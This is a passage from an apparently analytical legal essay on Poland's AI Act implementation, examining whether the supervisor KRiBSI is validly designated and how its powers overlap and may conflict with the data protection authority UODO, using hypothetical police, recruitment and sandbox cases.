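In the robbery case, a ministry employee would inspect the police software under the 2011 act on inspections in government administration, which applies to bodies that are not businesses. KRiBSI can ask the police to keep order during an inspection, normally with at least seven days' written notice, but here the police would be the ones under inspection. If KRiBSI then ordered changes to the software, the police could argue in court that Poland had not validly given it authority over Article 74(8) systems.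 The Polish court could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

### Whether Poland has validly designated anyone

If KRiBSI does not meet the directive's conditions and parliament has not chosen UODO, Poland has no valid authority for these systems. Wróblewski's 2024 argument implies this, and the ministry's memorandum also suggests it by leaving high-risk systems to later legislation.

From December 2027, police running the station search would have no valid market surveillance authority to receive their annual reports. If new face-matching software needed an outside assessment, no Polish body could legally carry it out, and the police might be unable to put the software into service. Someone harmed by a false match could still turn to UODO or the courts under data protection law, but there would be no supervision under the AI Act.

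This is the strongest of the three interpretations under EU law, mainly because of the staffing rule. KRiBSI will probably still act as the authority, because the Polish statute gives it the job and remains in force even if it conflicts with EU law. Parliament could remove the doubt by designating UODO as the authority for Article 74(8) systems, or by giving KRiBSI its own staff and budget and strengthening the protection of its members.

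### The special services

KRiBSI has no authority over the special services, such as the Internal Security Agency (ABW). Article 2(2) of the Polish act makes the Prime Minister responsible for inspecting their AI use or, if the government has one, the minister who coordinates the services. According to the memorandum, this would let the AI Act's rules apply to the services while protecting their methods, information and officers' identities.

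The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. But the ABW also investigates crimes, and the exemption does not apply to systems it uses for ordinary law enforcement. If its officers searched the same station footage for a suspect in a criminal case, Article 74(8) could apply, and the supervisor would have to meet the directive's conditions. A prime minister or minister does not meet them. The ministry had ruled out its own minister as the AI regulator for lack of independence.

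## Independence and the risk of conflicting decisions

Wróblewski's other objections concerned the many AI systems that process personal data without falling under Article 74(8). He wanted KRiBSI to leave data protection decisions to UODO, but he also wanted a say in any KRiBSI case that involved personal data.

### The seat on KRiBSI

UODO lost its seat on KRiBSI after the October 2024 draft, a change its president, Wróblewski, had requested. In his 2024 letter, he argued that his representative could take part in another authority's decisions only as an adviser or observer.

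Wróblewski relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice about the independence of data protection authorities. In *Commission v Austria* (C-614/10), which concerned a supervisor staffed by the Federal Chancellery, the court held that such an authority must be free from direct and indirect outside influence. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12, 2014), the court found that Hungary had breached EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it set up a new authority. The court reasoned that a supervisor who can lose the job at any time may start doing what the government wants. Wróblewski concluded that even potential influence can compromise independence.

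Neither case concerned a supervisor with a seat on another body, so his argument goes further than the rulings. It is most convincing when applied to Article 9 of the draft, which required members to help KRiBSI's chair carry out her tasks and to report on their own institution's AI work if she asked, so UODO's representative would have owed duties to the head of another authority. The vote was less of a threat, since UODO's president could still have reached a different conclusion in his own cases.

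Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, Marcin Wiącek, objected for a similar reason to his own office having a seat on KRiBSI. In his *Further opinion of the CHR on the draft law on artificial intelligence*, he pointed out that citizens could complain to him about KRiBSI's decisions. He would then have to examine decisions that his own representative had helped to make, even though nobody may be a judge in their own case. UODO could have faced the same conflict, because it supervises how KRiBSI handles personal data.

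The Ministry of Digital Affairs removed both seats. UODO welcomed this in its comments on the second draft, but asked for compulsory observer status, access to case files and the right to submit a reasoned position that KRiBSI would have to take into account. This affects how to read Hajduk's account of UODO's later criticism, because UODO wanted more influence over decisions but had not wanted a vote. The ministry replied in its table of responses that UODO could already attend as a permanent observer because it was a fundamental rights body.

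Article 19(3) of the final act allows these bodies to attend KRiBSI's meetings without a vote. In April 2026, Wróblewski called this satisfactory because it let him attend every meeting. He again asked for the right to submit a reasoned position, but parliament did not add it.

Article 21 also allows KRiBSI to make decisions by correspondence, which leaves observers no meeting to attend. His letter does not mention this gap in the right to attend. The act does not require KRiBSI to send observers the papers or respond to their views.

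UODO has a more definite role in choosing the deputy chairs, through its nominee on the selection panel (Article 32). According to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), a committee report on the bill, three deputies wanted to give the Commissioner for Human Rights a nominee too, which would have reduced the chair's nominees from two to one. They also proposed that the Sejm elect the chair by a three-fifths majority. Parliament adopted neither proposal, although Krzypkowska's 271 votes out of 435 would have met the three-fifths threshold.

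### When two authorities examine the same facts

UODO's *Comments of the President of the Polish SA on the draft Act* (2025) point out that the AI Act and the GDPR apply side by side and that neither takes precedence. Wróblewski warned that people could take the same matter to both authorities and receive different answers. He wanted the draft Polish act to specify how to settle disputes over which authority was competent.

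He cited *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), a 2023 judgment about Germany's competition authority. The authority had barred Facebook from combining users' data from other services and websites without their consent, partly because it considered the practice a breach of the GDPR. Meta argued that only a data protection authority could decide that.

The Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that a competition authority may examine whether a company has broken the GDPR if its own case requires it, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities. If one of them has already ruled on the conduct, the competition authority cannot depart from that ruling, although it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is unsure or a data protection case is pending, it must consult the authority concerned. It can continue alone if that authority does not object or does not reply within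 a reasonable time.

In his 2024 letter, Wróblewski treats the judgment as confirming that data protection authorities have exclusive competence to interpret the GDPR. That overstates the ruling, since the court let another regulator interpret the GDPR. The judgment does support his demand for consultation. It probably applies to AI regulators as well, because its reasoning is based on a general duty of cooperation between public authorities.

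#### A rejected job application

In 2028, after the high-risk rules take effect, a shop chain might use software to score job applications. A woman who gets a low score and receives a rejection within minutes might suspect that nobody read her application and that the software penalises career breaks.

She can complain to UODO that the chain left the decision entirely to a machine, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only in limited circumstances. UODO must examine her complaint and give her a decision, which she can challenge in court. She can also complain to KRiBSI that the software is biased and that the recruiters do not oversee it properly. Like the call-centre worker's complaint, this second complaint does not make her a party to any proceedings.

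Both authorities will want to know whether the recruiters really reviewed the software's rejections. If both decide that the recruiters did not and fine the chain, the chain can appeal both decisions, but to different courts.

| | UODO's decision | KRiBSI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| First appeal | Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw | Court of Competition and Consumer Protection |
| Final appeal | Supreme Administrative Court | Supreme Court, after a second-instance civil court |
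| The applicant's position | Party to her own case | Not a party |

The only parties in the competition court are KRiBSI and the company it investigated, so the applicant cannot defend a decision in her favour there (Dziennik Ustaw, Articles 65, 109 and 115). The administrative courts might find that the recruiters merely approved whatever the software suggested, while the civil courts find that they exercised real judgment, and neither system's highest court can overrule the other's.

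The ministry replied, correctly, that the competition court would hear only appeals against KRiBSI's decisions under the AI Act, and no GDPR cases. But Wróblewski was worried about two courts assessing the same facts. Poland already has this problem, because the competition court hears appeals against decisions by the competition, energy, telecoms and rail regulators, any of which may investigate a company that UODO is also investigating. Wróblewski accepted that the choice of court was up to the ministry.

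*Meta Platforms* would reduce the risk of conflict without removing it. If UODO had already found a breach of the GDPR, KRiBSI could not contradict that finding, but it could still decide that the chain's human oversight satisfied the AI Act. Both conclusions might be correct, because the laws set different tests. The court also addressed its instructions to regulators and did not settle what happens when the regulators' decisions reach separate courts.

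The order of the decisions could affect the size of the fines. Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, KRiBSI must consider whether another authority has "already" fined the company for the same conduct. UODO pointed out that this does not cover a later fine. If KRiBSI decided first, the company would have to rely on UODO to reduce the second fine, which the GDPR allows.

As a remedy, UODO proposed taking over cases involving personal data and cooperating with KRiBSI on them. But UODO says that most AI systems process personal data, so this could have taken away much of KRiBSI's work. Requiring KRiBSI to consult UODO before deciding would have been more proportionate.

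The ministry called a mechanism for resolving disputes premature because it was hard to predict whether any would arise. That is a weak answer, since UODO had listed six areas of overlap, including profiling, transparency and cybersecurity. Under the final act, KRiBSI "may" cooperate with UODO when it examines a complaint (Article 59(4)). Polish administrative law requires an authority to transfer a case outside its competence, but this rule does not help when both authorities are competent.

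### Whether KRiBSI's opinions bind UODO

The 2024 draft allowed KRiBSI to issue "interpretations" of the law, and Wróblewski objected that these could not bind him on data protection. The final act calls them individual opinions. To get one, a company pays 150 złoty, describes its situation and sets out its own view of the law. KRiBSI must reply within 30 days, or 60 if the case is especially complicated.

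If KRiBSI misses the deadline, the act treats it as having issued an opinion that agrees with the company (Article 12(3)). The company also gets its money back.

Under Article 13(1), an opinion binds KRiBSI and the "other state bodies" mentioned in Article 12(2), for the case and facts described in the request. Article 12(2) allows KRiBSI to consult other state bodies before it gives an opinion. Article 13(1) could cover only the bodies that KRiBSI consulted, or every body that it could have consulted. Either reading is a problem for UODO because it is a state body and an opinion could bind it.

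The developer of the recruitment software, for example, might want to check whether the software disadvantages ethnic minorities. This requires data on applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The AI Act allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only under tight conditions. The developer might tell KRiBSI that it meets these conditions, and KRiBSI might fail to reply in time.

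If Article 13 covers every state body, UODO is bound by the developer's own view even if nobody asked for UODO's. If it covers only consulted bodies, UODO is bound only if KRiBSI asked for its advice. UODO could then warn that the plan was illegal and still be bound by the developer's view, which would give it a reason to avoid advising KRiBSI at all.

EU law makes either result difficult to defend. KRiBSI's opinions may concern only the AI Act and the Polish act, and under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. The GDPR also requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. UODO could therefore argue that it must ignore an opinion that prevents it from enforcing the GDPR, and a court would probably agree. The ministry's general position, that UODO handles the GDPR and KRiBSI the AI Act, leads to the same conclusion. Wróblewski's objection was sound, but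 the Polish act does not reflect it.

The developer could counter by citing Article 15(5), under which following an opinion must not harm the company that requested it, as long as KRiBSI has not changed or withdrawn the opinion. A court could limit this protection to penalties under the AI Act, but the article contains no such limit.

The act provides some safeguards. KRiBSI cannot give an opinion on facts already the subject of proceedings before another authority, so a company cannot use an opinion to block an existing UODO case (Article 14). KRiBSI can also correct or withdraw a mistaken opinion, though it cannot change one that has had or may have irreversible effects. But Article 43 reserves only infringement orders and decisions for KRiBSI itself, so a ministry employee could apparently sign an opinion that purports to bind an independent authority.

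### Incident reports

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. A chapter in the first Polish draft would have required KRiBSI's chair to forward reports to UODO. Wróblewski complained that the chapter set no deadline and did not explain what UODO should do with the reports. It was also unclear whether these reports replaced the personal data breach notices that the GDPR requires organisations to send to UODO within 72 hours.

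Under the second draft, UODO would receive information about a report on request. UODO replied that it could not request information about a report it did not know existed. The ministry defended the rules as consistent with the AI Act and noted that UODO was on the list of recipients.

The final act has no chapter on incidents, so the AI Act's rules apply. When a report concerns a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform the fundamental rights bodies, including UODO. UODO will therefore learn of the incidents most likely to concern it. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches also still applies. If the recruitment software leaked applicants' files, the shop chain might have to notify UODO while the developer reported the same leak to KRiBSI.

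### Sandboxes

Article 57(10) of the AI Act requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities in regulatory sandboxes where the systems process personal data. Wróblewski wanted the Polish act to set out how this would work, including how the two authorities would exchange information.

Article 92 partly addresses this. UODO's president gives KRiBSI or the participants opinions on how they should handle personal data, and keeps his powers under the GDPR. The article sets no deadline for these opinions and does not require KRiBSI to consult UODO when it selects projects.

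These opinions can limit UODO's power to impose fines. Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, including the GDPR, if the authority responsible for them took an active part in supervising the sandbox and gave guidance. Unlike with KRiBSI's individual opinions, UODO would be held to its own advice.

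A company leaving a sandbox has 90 days to ask KRiBSI for an individual opinion. KRiBSI must reply within 14 days, but its silence does not count as agreement (Article 101).

### The general duty to cooperate

Outside sandboxes, UODO's duty to cooperate comes from Article 59a, which is one sentence long. Wróblewski called it a blank provision that repeated what the AI Act already required. The ministry agreed that the two authorities needed rules for working together, but said it could not list them in the Polish act yet because the field was new and changing quickly.

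Article 121 of the same act provides for the financial supervisor and KRiBSI to exchange the information and documents they need for their work, including legally protected information. The act has no similar provision for UODO, though the ministry could have written one without predicting how AI would develop. UODO can use its own GDPR powers to demand documents from the shop chain, but it has no equally clear right to the evidence KRiBSI has already collected.

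### The Article 77 list

Much of UODO's position depends on its status as a fundamental rights body. This status gives it access to documents, meetings and inspections, and lets it request infringement proceedings (Article 58). If KRiBSI discovers a risk to fundamental rights during proceedings, it must promptly tell the listed bodies (Article 63(3)).

When the ministry left UODO off its original list, Wróblewski objected that France, Malta and other countries were including their data protection authorities. The ministry corrected the list in May 2025, before KRiBSI existed, so the delay did little practical harm.

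Under Article 25, KRiBSI's chair now designates these bodies and updates the list, so UODO's access to KRiBSI depends partly on a list she keeps. She could hardly justify removing UODO, which clearly meets the AI Act's definition, but this dependence is a good reason to write UODO's status into the data protection act, which Wróblewski requested but Parliament did not do.

The table below sets out the result of each objection.

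| UODO's objection | Ministry's reply | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A seat on KRiBSI would threaten UODO's independence | It removed the seat and said UODO could observe | UODO can attend without a vote and names one member of the deputies' selection panel |
| Two authorities could reach conflicting decisions | They apply different laws, and a dispute mechanism is premature | KRiBSI may cooperate on complaints, but there is no dispute mechanism |
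| Appeals would go to different courts | The competition court will not hear GDPR cases | Separate appeal routes remain |
| KRiBSI cannot bind UODO on data protection | General reply that UODO handles GDPR matters | Opinions bind "other state bodies", possibly including UODO |
| The rules on incident reports were unclear | They matched the AI Act | The act has no incident chapter, so the AI Act's rules apply |
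| The duty to cooperate was too vague | Detailed rules were not yet possible | A one-sentence duty, plus UODO opinions in sandboxes |
| UODO was missing from the Article 77 list | It added UODO in May 2025 | UODO is listed, but its status is not written into the data protection act |
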